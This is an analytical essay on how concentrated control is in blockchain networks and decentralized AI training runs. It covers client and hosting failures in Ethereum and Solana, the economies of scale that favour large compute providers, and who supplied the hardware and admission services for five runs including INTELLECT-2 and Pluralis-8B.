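On 4 December 2025, nearly all the Ethereum nodes running Prysm, a consensus client, became overloaded while checking votes from other nodes that had fallen behind. Those votes were based on an old block, so Prysm rebuilt an earlier state of the chain to check each one, and some machines tried to do this more than 700 times at once. *Mainnet postmortems*, by Prysm's developer Offchain Labs, reports that participation fell to 75 per cent. Over about four and a half hours, Ethereum missed 248 of 1,344 blocks, and validators lost about 382 ether in rewards.

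Most users recovered after changing a setting. Transactions continued to become final because Prysm had less than a third of the network. Lighthouse, its largest competitor, now runs on more than half of the nodes, and a similar bug in Lighthouse would probably halt finality. A bug in a program with more than two thirds of the network might have a worse effect, finalizing an invalid chain.

Prysm had a similar fault in May 2023, when Ethereum twice stopped finalizing blocks, for about 25 minutes and about an hour. Prysm had only about 33 per cent of the network, but participation fell as low as 30.7 per cent because Teku, a separately written program, also had trouble with the old votes that affected Prysm. Lighthouse dropped those votes and kept working. Independently written programs can still fail together if their developers made the same design choice.

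This evidence also bears on Harding's argument that competing programs would weaken Bitcoin. Mismatched software has caused splits in Ethereum, but the network has also survived faults that would have stopped a network with one program. *Client diversity*, on Ethereum's own website, gives the example of a 2016 attack that made Geth read from disk tens of thousands of times per block. Nodes running other software kept the network going while developers repaired Geth.

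*A Consensus Layer Client Diversity Snapshot* (Data Always, 2025) found no meaningful rise in Lighthouse use among validators that used one block-building service in the two weeks after the Prysm failure. Many operators had already moved away from Prysm during the year, but this made Lighthouse too large. The share of blocks from proposers using only Lighthouse rose from 26 to 39 per cent, while Prysm's fell by about half.

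The execution client Geth is a more encouraging case. In January 2024, a bug in its competitor Nethermind took 8 per cent of validators offline, according to Blockworks' *Coinbase confronts client diversity risk following Nethermind bug*. Developers fixed it within four hours, but people then asked what would happen if Geth failed. A week later, 6 per cent of node operators had switched execution clients, according to Blockworks' *Big Geth users are diversifying their clients following Nethermind bug*. By June 2026, Geth's share of nodes had fallen from 63.9 to about 40 per cent.

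### How 100 owners can fail together

Suppose a network has 100 independent owners, each with one server and 1 per cent of the stake. The network stops finalizing blocks when more than a third of the stake is offline, which here means at least 34 servers. If each server is down 1 per cent of the time and the servers fail independently, the chance that at least 34 are down at any given moment is about 3 × 10⁻⁴², which is effectively zero.

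If 60 of the servers instead run on one host, which has its own outages 0.1 per cent of the time, the network halts for about nine hours a year. The average number of servers offline rises only from 1 to 1.06, so the danger would be hard to detect from the owners' uptime records. The Nakamoto coefficient for stopping the network is 34 if the auditor counts owners but 1 if they count hosts.

If the owners split the 60 servers equally between two such hosts, a failure at one host still leaves 70 servers. The network halts only if at least four of those are also down, or if both hosts fail at once. Its expected downtime falls from nine hours a year to about six minutes, as long as the hosts don't share an internet connection or anything else that could fail.

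When stakes are unequal, the number of owners on a host can overstate or understate the risk from an outage. The network survives the outage if the 60 owners on one host have only 25 per cent of the stake between them, but not if 20 large owners with 40 per cent share a host.

A training run in which every node has a full copy of the model would only slow down during an outage at one hosting provider. But using many hosts doesn't help if the nodes all exchange updates through one storage service and that service fails. The nodes in Covenant-72B all exchanged updates through Cloudflare.

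### Why operators go back to the same hosts

Latitude advertised Solana servers from under $1,400 a month and promised lower costs than Amazon. A small validator that barely breaks even can't easily pay extra for an unusual location. Popular hosts also have suitable machines ready and customers who have already solved the common problems.

According to Four Pillars, Ethereum nodes that receive messages late get a lower score from their neighbours, which pushes them further from the centre of the network and delays their messages even more. An operator who moves to a region with few nodes may therefore get a worse connection, even though the move would make the network safer.

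Operators lose very little by staying with a shared host. The validators that Teraswitch cut off together missed about 333 SOL in rewards, which is less than 3 SOL (about $160 at the early December price) for every million staked. Solana doesn't fine validators for being offline. Each operator would pay the whole cost of moving, while nearly all the benefit would go to others.

Ethereum gives operators a stronger reason to avoid failing at the same time. If finality stops for more than about half an hour, offline validators begin to lose part of their deposits, and the losses accelerate. Changing software also costs much less than moving servers. Both factors probably helped reduce Geth's share, though they haven't prevented Lighthouse's rise.

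### Whether a host can be replaced in time

Defenders of these networks reply that hosts have no lasting control, because a validator can rent another server within days. The Hetzner case supports them, since Solana kept running after the company expelled a large part of the network's validators. Where censorship by a single host is a concern, this is an important advantage over a service that runs entirely on that host's machines.

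But an outage like Teraswitch's ends before operators can move to another host. They need a second server in place beforehand, on a different network, and someone has to pay for it while it sits idle. Triton One, an infrastructure company that uses Teraswitch, rerouted its traffic to spare capacity during the outage. Coinbase has recommended splitting validators across several hosts.

Changing hosting companies may not be enough if the threat comes from a government, because a validator that moves from Amazon to another American host is still subject to US courts. The United States has 31 per cent of Ethereum's nodes, and the European Union has about 39 per cent. The Block reports that the US Securities and Exchange Commission claimed jurisdiction over Ethereum transactions in 2022 because most nodes were in the United States.

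How quickly an AI network can recover from losing a host also depends on whether spare hardware is available. A Solana validator needs one powerful server, while a node in Covenant-72B needed eight recent GPUs, which fewer companies rent out. If a host expelled many such nodes at once, their owners would all be looking for the same scarce machines and might have to wait much longer than a few days.

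## Which economies of scale in AI compute favour large providers

A small Solana validator stays with a popular host mainly because the alternatives cost more. AI hardware is far more expensive than a validator's server, so cost differences could decide who supplies compute to an AI network at all. Whether a few providers take over depends partly on how large their cost advantage is.

### A fixed reward shared by contribution

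Arnosti and Weinberg worked this out for Bitcoin. Their model also suits an AI network that creates a fixed number of new tokens each day and divides them among providers according to the work each does.

Set the total reward at 1, and let provider i buy qᵢ units of compute at a cost of cᵢ each. If the whole network has Q units, the provider's profit is

qᵢ/Q − cᵢqᵢ.

Buying another unit increases the provider's share but also dilutes the units it already has. For a provider with share sᵢ, the extra income from one more unit is (1 − sᵢ)/Q. It keeps buying until this equals cᵢ, which gives sᵢ = 1 − cᵢQ. The shares of the n active providers add up to 1, so Q = (n − 1)/Σc and

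sᵢ = 1 − cᵢ(n − 1)/Σc.

It also follows that each provider's profit is sᵢ², so profits are more unequal than shares. With five providers, the results are:

| Cost per unit | Share of the network | Share of all profit |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 29% | 37% |
| 1.05 | 26% | 29% |
| 1.10 | 22% | 21% |
| 1.20 | 15% | 10% |
| 1.30 | 8% | 3% |

If all five had the same costs, it would take three of them to exceed half of the network. Here it takes two.

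A provider drops out when its cost reaches Σc/(n − 1), which is 1.41 in this example. Arnosti and Weinberg test whether a provider can survive by adding up the percentages by which each cheaper rival undercuts it. If the total reaches 100, the provider leaves. A single rival with 20 per cent lower costs takes at least 20 per cent of the network, but thousands of other providers can still operate. With five such rivals, the total reaches 100 and all the others leave.

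The model predicts even more concentration when unit costs fall with size. Even if a second machine costs 98.6 per cent as much as the first, and unit costs keep falling by about 0.7 per cent with every doubling in size, the network has room for at most 100 providers. But this limit assumes that the savings continue at every size, and real savings run out at some point.

The basic model assumes that the reward is fixed, that pay is exactly proportional to contribution, that providers know each other's costs, and that each can buy as much hardware as it wants at a constant price. The last assumption fails when chips are scarce, or when a provider is a person with one gaming computer. The assumption of a fixed reward fits token networks better than rental marketplaces, where more customers bring in more money. In the model, a higher token price increases the reward and attracts more hardware,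 but doesn't change each provider's share.

### Fast links

Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, compare the connections available to AI chips. GPUs inside one server exchange hundreds of gigabytes per second, and servers in the same cluster exchange tens of gigabytes. Participants connected over the internet typically manage hundreds of megabits per second, roughly 10,000 times less than GPUs in one server. Messages between participants take tens of milliseconds or more, rather than a few microseconds.

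Pluralis used its own machines and strangers' GPUs to train Pluralis-8B, a model with 8.6 billion parameters, in May and June 2026. For the same rated computing power, the run processed 63 per cent as many tokens as a centralized cluster of H100s training a similar model. A cluster would therefore need 37 per cent less computing power for the same work. If that were also the difference in cost, three such clusters would be enough to drive everyone else out of a fixed-reward network.

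But this comparison uses rated computing power, and gaming cards cost much less than H100s for the same rated power. Comparing by cost could cancel the difference or reverse it. Slow links do appear to leave chips idle. GPUs were busy 42 to 50 per cent of the time in the slices of the model that outsiders helped to run, compared with 81 to 87 per cent in the slices that Pluralis ran alone. Slow links explain only part of this gap, because Pluralis had also put spare machines in the outsiders' slices.

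Fast links give less of an advantage when sites exchange data less often. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, simulated training a model like DeepSeek-V3 at several sites. To keep the chips busy half the time, the sites need connections of 324 gigabits per second if they exchange data at every training step, but only 1.7 gigabits per second if they exchange it every 300 steps. That is still 28 times a typical household's upload speed, so home users would also need to compress the data heavily.

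### Enough memory for the model

Ordinary training takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, to hold the parameter, its gradient and the running averages that the optimizer uses to turn gradients into parameter changes. A 72-billion-parameter model needs about 1.15 terabytes. Eight B200s can hold that, while a gaming card with 24 gigabytes has room for about 1.5 billion parameters.

A provider needs a minimum amount of memory to take part, whatever price it offers, but having more than that gives it no further advantage. Pluralis lowered the minimum to 24 gigabytes by splitting the model into slices. However, all the slices have to run at the pace of the slowest one, so the operator needs spare machines in case providers leave.

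### The penalty for splitting a run

A DiLoCo run also loses quality as it adds nodes, even if their connections are perfect. Drift between the nodes' separate copies of the model between exchanges is the usual explanation, but it can't be the whole cause. In *How Inner Optimizers Shape Replica Scaling*, Belilovsky, Horoi and colleagues (2026) found a similar penalty when the nodes averaged their copies after every step. With many nodes, each one processes only a small part of the batch, so its gradient is noisy. Its optimizer rescales that gradient before the averaging, which gives a different result from averaging the gradients first and then rescaling.

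Epoch AI interprets the results from Charles and colleagues to mean that a training run on eight nodes needs 1.5 times as much compute as a run on one node to produce an equally good model. If this penalty grows as a power of the number of nodes, the exponent is 0.195 (8^0.195 ≈ 1.5), and a run on 10,000 nodes would need about six times as much compute as a centralized one (10,000^0.195 ≈ 6).

This is a long way to extrapolate from eight nodes, and the starting figure depends on model size. Charles and colleagues found that loss (the model's prediction error) falls with the number of parameters to the power 0.0953. Compute grows with the square of the number of parameters, because larger models also train on more text. A run whose loss is a fraction x too high therefore needs about (1 + x)²¹ times the compute to catch up. The right-hand column below applies this formula to three studies,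 including Horoi, Thérien and colleagues (2026), in *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?*

| Study | Parameters | Nodes | Method | Extra loss | Compute needed, relative to centralized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charles and colleagues | 35 million | 8 | DiLoCo | 3.9% | 2.2 times |
| Charles and colleagues | 2.4 billion | 8 | DiLoCo | 1.1% | 1.3 times |
| Horoi and colleagues | 178 million | 128 | DiLoCo | 16.5% | 25 times |
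| Horoi and colleagues | 178 million | 128 | IsoLoCo | 9.7% | 7 times |
| Belilovsky and colleagues | 512 million | 96 | DiLoCo with AdamW | 12% | 11 times |
| Belilovsky and colleagues | 512 million | 96 | DiLoCo with SPlus | 2.1% | 1.5 times |

AdamW is the standard optimizer, and SPlus is a newer one that evens out the noise in each node's update. IsoLoCo instead changes the averaging step so that a few dominant directions don't outweigh the rest.

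At 128 nodes, Epoch AI's formula predicts a penalty of 2.6, far below the 25 measured for ordinary DiLoCo. But Horoi and colleagues kept the total batch fixed, which left each node with only about 4,000 tokens per step, and a large run would give each node much more. The SPlus figure understates the penalty because it compares SPlus only with itself. Another optimizer did better on a single cluster, and compared with that optimizer, SPlus on 96 nodes needs two to three times the compute. The six-fold penalty at 10,000 nodes is therefore a guess. It might be smaller with better methods and would probably be much larger with older ones.

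The penalty depends on the number of separate copies of the model, not on the number of GPUs. Twenty nodes with 500 GPUs each incur a much smaller penalty than 10,000 nodes with one each, so an operator who wants the best model for the money has a reason to prefer a few large providers. Pluralis decided against adding machines to its busiest slice because more copies could have drifted further apart and slowed learning. Splitting the model into slices eases this conflict by letting several small owners share one copy.

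### Buying chips

Epoch AI estimates that five American companies known as hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024.

Nvidia's sales have since become less concentrated. According to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), hyperscalers accounted for $60.1 billion of the company's $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue, or 56 per cent. The growth rates in the same summary imply a share of about 69 per cent a year earlier. In *Nvidia CFO says about half of its data center business…* (Estrada, 2026), the company's finance chief, Colette Kress, presents this as diversification.

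However, most of the other customers are not small providers. They include national AI programmes, large companies and specialist clouds such as CoreWeave. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia has said that its top four or five customers accounted for about half of its data-centre revenue between 2024 and 2026. Fortune (2025) reported that two unnamed customers accounted for 39 per cent of Nvidia's total revenue in one quarter, though these could be server makers that buy chips for many final owners.

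A company that designs its own AI chips can avoid part of Nvidia's markup. Nvidia's gross margin is 74.8 per cent, so the average buyer pays about four times what the product costs Nvidia to make. Only a company that needs an enormous number of chips can justify the design costs, and no group of small providers has a comparable option. Epoch AI estimates that Google has the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, with almost 4 million of that total provided by its own TPU chips. Large buyers may also get bulk discounts from Nvidia, but their size is unclear because Nvidia doesn't publish what each customer pays.

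Large buyers also get new chips sooner. In November 2026, Nvidia named five clouds that were receiving its latest system, Vera Rubin NVL72: CoreWeave, Google Cloud, Microsoft's Azure, Oracle's cloud and Nebius. A new generation usually does more work for the same money, so providers that have to wait for it compete with more expensive compute.

### Dependence on Nvidia

Nvidia supplies most of the AI compute of every hyperscaler except Google. The decentralized runs depend on Nvidia even more. Covenant AI asked for Nvidia B200s, and outsiders contributed only Nvidia GPUs to Pluralis-8B. The coefficient for chip suppliers in these runs is 1, no matter how many people own the machines.

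Nvidia can decide who gets its next generation of chips and at what price. This is weaker than control over the training itself, because Nvidia has no obvious way to stop a run on chips it has already sold. Its commitments to buy from suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion, according to secwatch.observer, and this probably leaves less factory capacity for rival chipmakers. Nvidia has also agreed to acquire Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, so a decentralized project could soon depend on one company for both its hardware and the site where it publishes its model.

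### Power and cooling

Bitcoin miners need cheap electricity to make a profit, but its price matters much less for new AI chips. Epoch AI's plan for a 10-gigawatt network allows about 2.7 kilowatts per GPU, including cooling and other equipment. At 6.2 cents per kilowatt-hour, the price at which a typical Bitcoin miner breaks even, that power costs 17 cents an hour. A B200 GPU rents for about $6.25 an hour. Doubling the electricity price would raise the miner's electricity bill to twice its income, but would add less than 3 per cent to the cost of renting a B200.

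Electricity matters more for older hardware. For a GPU that rents for $1.25 an hour and uses half as much power, the same price increase would add about 7 per cent. Someone running an old card at home on an expensive electricity contract could therefore be at a real disadvantage.

The more serious obstacle is heat. The plan allows nearly 200 kilowatts for each rack of 72 GPUs, far more than the wiring or cooling in an office or a house can handle. A small company can own such a rack but has to keep it in someone else's data centre, which adds to the kind of shared hosting that made Solana vulnerable.

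### Borrowing costs and ageing chips

Most of the cost of AI compute is the hardware, so interest rates can matter more than electricity prices. If a provider borrows P at interest rate r and repays it evenly over L years, the yearly cost is

P × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−L).

Hardware that costs $100 and lasts four years works out to $28.20 a year if financed at 5 per cent interest and $35.03 at 15 per cent. The rates are illustrative, but a large, profitable company does borrow far more cheaply than a startup. At these rates, the large company's hardware costs 19 per cent less per year. In Arnosti and Weinberg's model, six companies with that advantage would be enough to exclude the startup if hardware were the only cost.

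Nvidia also lends to its customers by letting them pay later. The investor Tunguz notes that Nvidia's average wait for payment rose from 45 to 60 days in one quarter, which Kress attributed to extended terms for "certain investment-grade customers". An extra 15 days at 5 per cent interest is worth only 0.2 per cent of the price, although the customers with extended terms presumably got more than 15 extra days.

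The useful life of a chip makes a bigger difference. At 5 per cent interest, hardware that earns money for five years costs 37 per cent less per year than hardware that lasts three. Chips go out of date quickly. By January 2026, the H100 accounted for less than 10 per cent of Nvidia's AI revenue and the newer B300 for most of it, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. A large cloud can keep its older chips earning by moving them to less demanding work. Small owners can do the same if a decentralized network offers them such work, so this advantage need not stay with large providers.

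### Keeping the chips busy

An idle GPU still costs money. If a GPU costs $2 an hour to own, each hour of useful work costs $2.22 when it is busy 90 per cent of the time and $4.44 at 45 per cent.

Large providers can keep a larger share of their machines busy because their customers don't all need them at once. Suppose each customer's demand has a standard deviation equal to its average, and customers' demands are independent. A provider with N customers that keeps enough capacity for total demand two standard deviations above average needs 1 + 2/√N times the average total demand. With one customer, it uses a third of its capacity on average. With 100 customers it uses 83 per cent, and with 10,000 it uses 98 per cent.

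But a provider doesn't need to own all the machines to get this benefit. A marketplace can send many customers to many small owners, which gives the economy of scale to the matching service instead. A training run avoids most of the problem because it can use every suitable GPU continuously until it ends. Shortages also help small owners. Nvidia (2025) said in its November 2025 results announcement that "cloud GPUs are sold out", so owners of even inconvenient GPUs may find customers. The advantage of large clouds would be more visible if supply exceeded demand.

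### The cost of admitting and checking each node

Checking a node's work takes some effort, however small the node is. If a check takes 1 per cent as much effort as the work of an eight-GPU node, the same check takes 8 per cent as much as the work of a one-GPU node. Solana's flat voting fee similarly burdens small validators more than large ones.

Joining Pluralis-8B also took a fixed amount of time. A new machine spent 400 steps receiving updated parameters, then another 100 processing text that didn't count towards the run's progress. At about 50 seconds a step, this took seven hours. A provider who stayed for one day lost 29 per cent of that time, while one who stayed for 40 days lost less than 1 per cent.

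The network also slowed after outsiders joined. Requests to the shared directory that nodes use to find each other took nine to ten times as long, and averaging in the outsiders' slices took up to eight times as long. Most of this happened in the background, so training continued, but Avraham and colleagues still limited how quickly machines could join and removed those that failed two averaging rounds out of three. An operator can spread this overhead over more useful work by requiring nodes to be larger and stay longer, which can exclude small providers even if nobody intends to.

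### Hardware that is already paid for

Someone who bought a GPU for games or research doesn't have to earn back its price. Lending it to a network adds only electricity, wear and some inconvenience, so the owner can charge less than a data centre. But each owner has only a little spare hardware and can't use the low cost to expand.

In the earlier example with five providers, suppose idle machines supply 40 per cent of the network. The four cheapest commercial providers then have 22, 18, 14 and 6 per cent, and the fifth drops out. Exceeding half the network now takes three parties instead of two. Idle hardware makes the network more decentralized, but small commercial providers lose the largest proportion of their share, since every commercial provider loses a similar number of percentage points.

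Epoch AI put the total stock of AI compute at 15.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, with less than 2 per cent in any one data centre. Some of it must be idle for long periods, but Epoch AI expects decentralized projects to reach only a fraction of the total and could not say exactly how much.

Folding@home is the best evidence of how much computing power volunteers will give. At its peak in 2020, when many people wanted to help with COVID-19 research, the network was faster than the world's 500 largest supercomputers combined. Volunteers left as the emergency faded, and its capacity fell far below that peak. AI hardware has also overtaken it. About 2,500 H100s match the network's peak speed on paper, though only with the less precise arithmetic that AI training uses.

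A network can pay owners of idle hardware to stay, but payment also makes it worthwhile for companies to buy hardware specifically for the network. Those companies are subject to all the economies of scale that owners of idle hardware avoid. Idle hardware is therefore most likely to keep a network decentralized while rewards are modest.

### Larger models and less frequent exchange

If a sliced model becomes twice as wide, the data that nodes pass between slices doubles but the computation quadruples, so the nodes spend a smaller share of their time communicating. Because of this "square-cube law", a slow connection hinders a large model less than a small one. But the large model needs more memory, and so more slices or larger nodes.

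Training runs in which every node has a full copy of the model also benefit from larger models. Charles and colleagues found that the penalty for using eight nodes shrank steadily as models grew, and that runs with two nodes did slightly better than ordinary training at 4 and 10 billion parameters. Larger models also worked with longer gaps between exchanges, up to the 300 steps the researchers tested.

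*Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) found the opposite for very long intervals. An interval of 1,000 steps made little difference to a model with 160 million parameters but clearly harmed models with 600 million and 1.5 billion. The smallest model was trained on different text from the 600-million one, so size may not be the only cause. Large models probably make decentralized training more efficient, but operators can't assume they can keep extending the interval.

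### Reinforcement learning

After a model has learned from text, developers often improve it through reinforcement learning. The model attempts many problems, software scores the attempts, and the training process makes the better ones more likely. Generating the attempts is easy to distribute over the internet because nodes don't have to communicate with each other while they work. The nodes can also use a version of the model that is two to five training steps out of date.

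Running a model also takes less memory than training it, at about 2 bytes per parameter instead of 16. A model with 32 billion parameters takes about 64 gigabytes to run and 512 to train. Prime Intellect used more than 800 nodes to improve a model of this size, INTELLECT-2. The nodes that produced attempts used four times as much compute as those that updated the model, so roughly 80 per cent of the computation could run on scattered machines.

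Reinforcement learning may be the best opportunity for small providers, especially as developers spend more of their compute on it. But an operator can still find a single cluster more convenient. Prime Intellect's next, larger run, INTELLECT-3, was centralized. A small group of nodes also still handles the updates to the model, so spreading the model's attempts at tasks across many providers does little to spread control.

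### Limits on large sites

A company that wants a very large data centre may have trouble finding enough electricity. Epoch AI reports that US grid requests for 200 megawatts or more take over 55 months to process. Utilities also worry about building expensive power lines for a customer that might go bankrupt. Smaller sites can use spare capacity in many places, which one estimate puts at 76 gigawatts nationwide if data centres reduce their use for about 22 hours a year when demand peaks.

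These limits favour smaller sites but not necessarily smaller owners, because one company can build at all the suitable locations and link them. Epoch AI calculated that a private network connecting 23 sites would add less than 1 per cent to their construction cost. At $12 million per megawatt, even a modest 10-megawatt site costs $120 million, excluding chips. Electricity shortages are therefore more likely to produce distributed training by large companies than decentralized training by many small ones.

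### Mining, staking and AI compared

Bitcoin mining fits the contest model most closely, because the reward is fixed and miners' running costs differ widely. *A Mean Field Games Model for Cryptocurrency Mining* (2019) also finds that cheaper energy or better equipment helps one miner become dominant. Staking removes most of the hardware costs but adds delegation and tradable tokens. AI compute has the hardware costs of mining, plus problems that neither kind of blockchain has, because its machines have to work together on one model.

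| Force | Bitcoin mining | Staking | AI compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random rewards | Strong push towards pools | Weak | Absent if the network pays for all verified work |
| Electricity price | Decides who makes a profit | Very small | A few per cent for new chips, more for old ones |
| Access to chips | Strong, with specialized machines | Weak | Strong, and most networks depend on Nvidia |
| Cost of capital | Strong | Weaker, since coins don't wear out | Strong, since chips age quickly |
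| Fast links | Weak | Strong on Solana, weaker on Ethereum | Strong for sliced models, weaker with rare exchanges |
| Memory | None | Weak | An entry requirement, which slicing lowers |
| Penalty for many participants | None | Weak | Strong with older methods, falling with newer ones |
| Fixed cost per participant | Small within a pool | Strong on Solana, weaker on Ethereum | Strong for small nodes and short stays |
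| Keeping hardware busy | Weak, since machines can always mine | None | Strong for rentals, weak during a training run |
| Tradable tokens for delegated stake | None | Helped Lido grow | Possible in token networks |
| Idle hardware | Ordinary computers are useless | Little effect | Helps small owners while rewards are modest |
| Work that splits easily | Guessing splits perfectly | Not relevant | Helps in reinforcement learning |
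| Limits on large sites | Miners spread to cheap power | None | Favour more sites, but not necessarily more owners |

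## Who supplied the compute in decentralized training runs

Outsiders have supplied compute for five large training runs since 2024: Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-1 and INTELLECT-2, Nous Research's Consilience, Covenant AI's Covenant-72B and Pluralis's Pluralis-8B. In the table, the hardware row gives the smallest number of owners who together supplied more than half of the compute. Each of the other rows gives the number of parties that could block that part of the run. "At most" means the figure assumes every node had a separate owner.

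| Layer | INTELLECT-1 (2024) | INTELLECT-2 (2025) | Consilience (2025) | Covenant-72B (2026) | Pluralis-8B (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | at most 8 | unknown | unknown | at most 9 in an average round | probably 1 |
| Shared connection or storage | 1 (Tailscale) | 1 (the operator's relay servers) | unknown | 1 (Cloudflare) | 1 (the operator's cloud storage) |
| Software | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
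| Admission | 1 | 1 | 1 | open registration | 1 |
| Choosing or combining updates | all nodes together | 1 | unknown | 1, if one validator decides | 1 |
| Rule changes | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The software scores are less serious than they look, at least for Prime Intellect and Pluralis, because both published their code and someone else could continue the work. The other scores of 1 are mostly for services that only the operator ran.

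### Approved participants in INTELLECT-1

INTELLECT-1 ran for 42 days in October and November 2024. It started with four nodes, each with eight H100 GPUs, and grew to 14 nodes. *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) counted 30 independent providers over the whole run, so at least 16 of them were absent at any given moment.

If the 14 nodes had separate owners, it took eight owners to exceed half of the compute, up from three at the start. The real figures could be lower, because nobody has published how much each provider gave. The acknowledgements name 26 suppliers, including five recognizable organizations: Arcee AI, Autonolas, Hugging Face, Hyperbolic and SemiAnalysis. Most of the others are listed by screen names, such as @mev_pete and washout_segment_0b. Employees of Arcee AI and Hugging Face also co-wrote the report, so some suppliers were partners in the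 project.

The nodes were in no more than eight data centres. At the peak of 14 nodes, the four fullest data centres must have held at least eight nodes, a majority, so the hosting coefficient was at most 4. All the nodes also communicated through Tailscale, a commercial service that links computers into a private network.

Four of the 12 active nodes once dropped out together, and the team had to restart from a saved copy of the model. A provider or data centre hosting a third of the nodes could therefore set the run back, but not end it.

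Prime Intellect's launch announcement, *INTELLECT–1*, invited anyone to contribute compute, but Lidin and colleagues class the run as whitelisted. These descriptions can both be right if anyone could offer a node and Prime Intellect decided which offers to accept. The software averaged every node's update without scoring it first, so choosing participants carefully was probably the main protection against sabotage.

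### Outside help without control in INTELLECT-2

*INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes two weeks of reinforcement learning in which outsiders generated attempts at mathematics and coding problems, and a cluster that Prime Intellect trusted used those attempts to update the model. Outsiders may have supplied roughly 80 per cent of the compute, but the trusted cluster made all the updates.

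Prime Intellect could check the outsiders' work with little compute, so it didn't have to trust them. Each node recorded a fingerprint of the model's internal values after every 32 generated tokens. A trusted validator then recomputed those values, up to 100 times faster than the node had generated the text, and could tell if the node had used a smaller or altered model. A formula assigned the problems so that nodes couldn't pick easy ones. The system penalized and expelled any node whose submitted file failed the checks.

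A new node also had to register and wait for an invitation from Prime Intellect's orchestrator, the program that assigned work. Nodes downloaded each new version of the model from relay servers, which accepted connections only from nodes already in the run. Jaghouar and colleagues acknowledge that the central orchestrator could be a single point of failure.

The number of owners is much less certain than the number of nodes. Epoch AI counted more than 800 nodes, but Jaghouar and colleagues thank only 18 contributors, eight of whom also appear in the INTELLECT-1 list. Those 18 may be only the largest contributors or the ones who gave a name. If they supplied nearly everything, they averaged about 44 nodes each.

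Prime Intellect built INTELLECT-2 from QwQ-32B, a finished model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Alibaba alone therefore almost certainly supplied most of the compute behind INTELLECT-2's final weights, before any volunteer joined.

### Consilience and its whitelist

Nous Research trained Consilience, a 40-billion-parameter model, on its Psyche network, which uses the Solana blockchain for coordination. At first, only whitelisted machines could supply compute, according to the company's *Announcing Nous Psyche on Solana*. *Democratizing AI*, also from Nous Research, calls this the first step towards a fully decentralized network.

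A whitelist gives admission a coefficient of 1 because one party decides who joins, but it doesn't show how many owners are on the list or how much compute each supplies. Nous Research's *The Next Phase of Psyche* calls Consilience the largest distributed pretraining run up to that time, but we can't tell from a run's size who supplied the machines. Consilience is therefore weak evidence about decentralization, and no evidence of who would supply an open version of Psyche.

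### How Covenant-72B selected updates

Covenant AI's system for checking strangers' updates, called Gauntlet, worked in rounds of about 21 minutes:

1. Each node trained for 20 minutes, compressed its update and uploaded it to its own Cloudflare storage account, where the other participants could read it.
2. A validator ran quick checks on every node, for example that it was online and had the current version of the model.
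3. The validator chose some of the nodes and tested how much each one's update improved the model on a small batch of text.
4. Because a single small batch gives a noisy result, the validator also kept a long-term rating of each node, similar to a chess rating.
5. The validator combined all this into a final score, selected up to 20 updates and announced its choice. Every node then downloaded the selected updates, averaged them and applied the result.

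Covenant AI had already tried Gauntlet on a model with 1.2 billion parameters over 20,000 rounds. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (2025) reports that validators could compare five nodes per round. Scores varied a lot between rounds, but the nodes' ranking was consistent enough for the ratings to separate good nodes from bad ones quickly. At five nodes per round, a validator would test each of the roughly 24 active nodes in Covenant-72B about every 1 hour and 45 minutes.

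The comparison works only if the validator and the nodes start from the same copy of the model. In an early version of Gauntlet, the copies diverged, and the team struggled to tell whether a poor score came from a bad update or a mismatch between copies. A scoring system like this therefore needs one agreed reference model, though not necessarily a single company to maintain it.

Gauntlet also rescaled each update relative to the median size, so a party's influence depended mainly on how many of the selected updates it had submitted.

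The selection of updates was more centralized. Lidin and colleagues describe a single validator choosing them, which gives that layer a coefficient of 1. If several validators' scores counted, the coefficient depends on how much weight Bittensor gave each one.

Covenant AI also controlled the training recipe. When fewer nodes took part than the schedule required, it held the learning rate (which sets the size of each training step) constant for 13,500 steps to allow for a longer run. It later reduced the size of the outer steps because progress slowed. After the network finished, the company produced the chat version offline by training the model on another 14.8 billion tokens.

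### Who owned Covenant-72B's nodes

If every update came from a separate owner, it took nine owners to supply more than half of the 16.9 updates in an average round, and 11 owners to supply more than half in a full round. These figures are based on updates rather than GPUs because some participants had more than the minimum of eight B200s.

At least 70 accounts contributed during the run. Lidin and colleagues call this a lower bound on the number of participants because an account can change hands. But the number could also be lower than 70, because one party can hold several accounts. Determining which effect was larger would require knowing who owned the accounts.

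Gauntlet checks for copied work, not common ownership, so it can't show how many separate owners supplied the compute. A company that ran nine nodes honestly would pass every test and supply most of the updates in an average round. Renting the hardware would cost about $450 an hour, which a small company could afford.

The rules may have encouraged owners to split their hardware. Every node had the same 20 minutes and the same batch size, and the rescaling kept large updates from dominating. Someone with 16 GPUs would probably have had more influence with two accounts than with one large node. If owners did this, the number of accounts overstates how widely ownership was spread.

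The run's dependence on Cloudflare is less serious, because Gauntlet needs only storage where nodes can leave files for each other. Participants could probably have moved their accounts to another storage company.

### Getting into Pluralis-8B

Pluralis ran every node itself for the first 5,000 of the run's 60,000 steps. It then opened the run to the public, with a limit of 60 outside nodes at a time. Outsiders filled those places within two days, and the run remained full for the next five weeks.

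Avraham and colleagues report that outsiders contributed 330 nodes over the whole run, and that 208 internet addresses gained admission. They thank 176 node operators in the acknowledgements, which is the closest figure to a number of owners. Each operator had just under two nodes on average, but the distribution is unknown, so a few could have had many.

There was clearly no shortage of willing providers at the scale of Pluralis's run. Pluralis admitted 34 per cent of the 612 clients that tried to join, counted by internet address, after a median wait of 5.8 hours. Clients kept retrying and made 3.3 million requests in total, nearly all of which failed, mostly because the run was full.

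All outsiders had to go through the Authorizer, a single admission service that Pluralis ran. It could check a machine's memory and connection, confirm that its software was unmodified and assign it to a slice of the model. It then issued a signed pass, which other nodes could verify without contacting Pluralis. The passes soon expired, so Pluralis could remove anyone by refusing to renew their pass. It could also change the entry requirements during the run.

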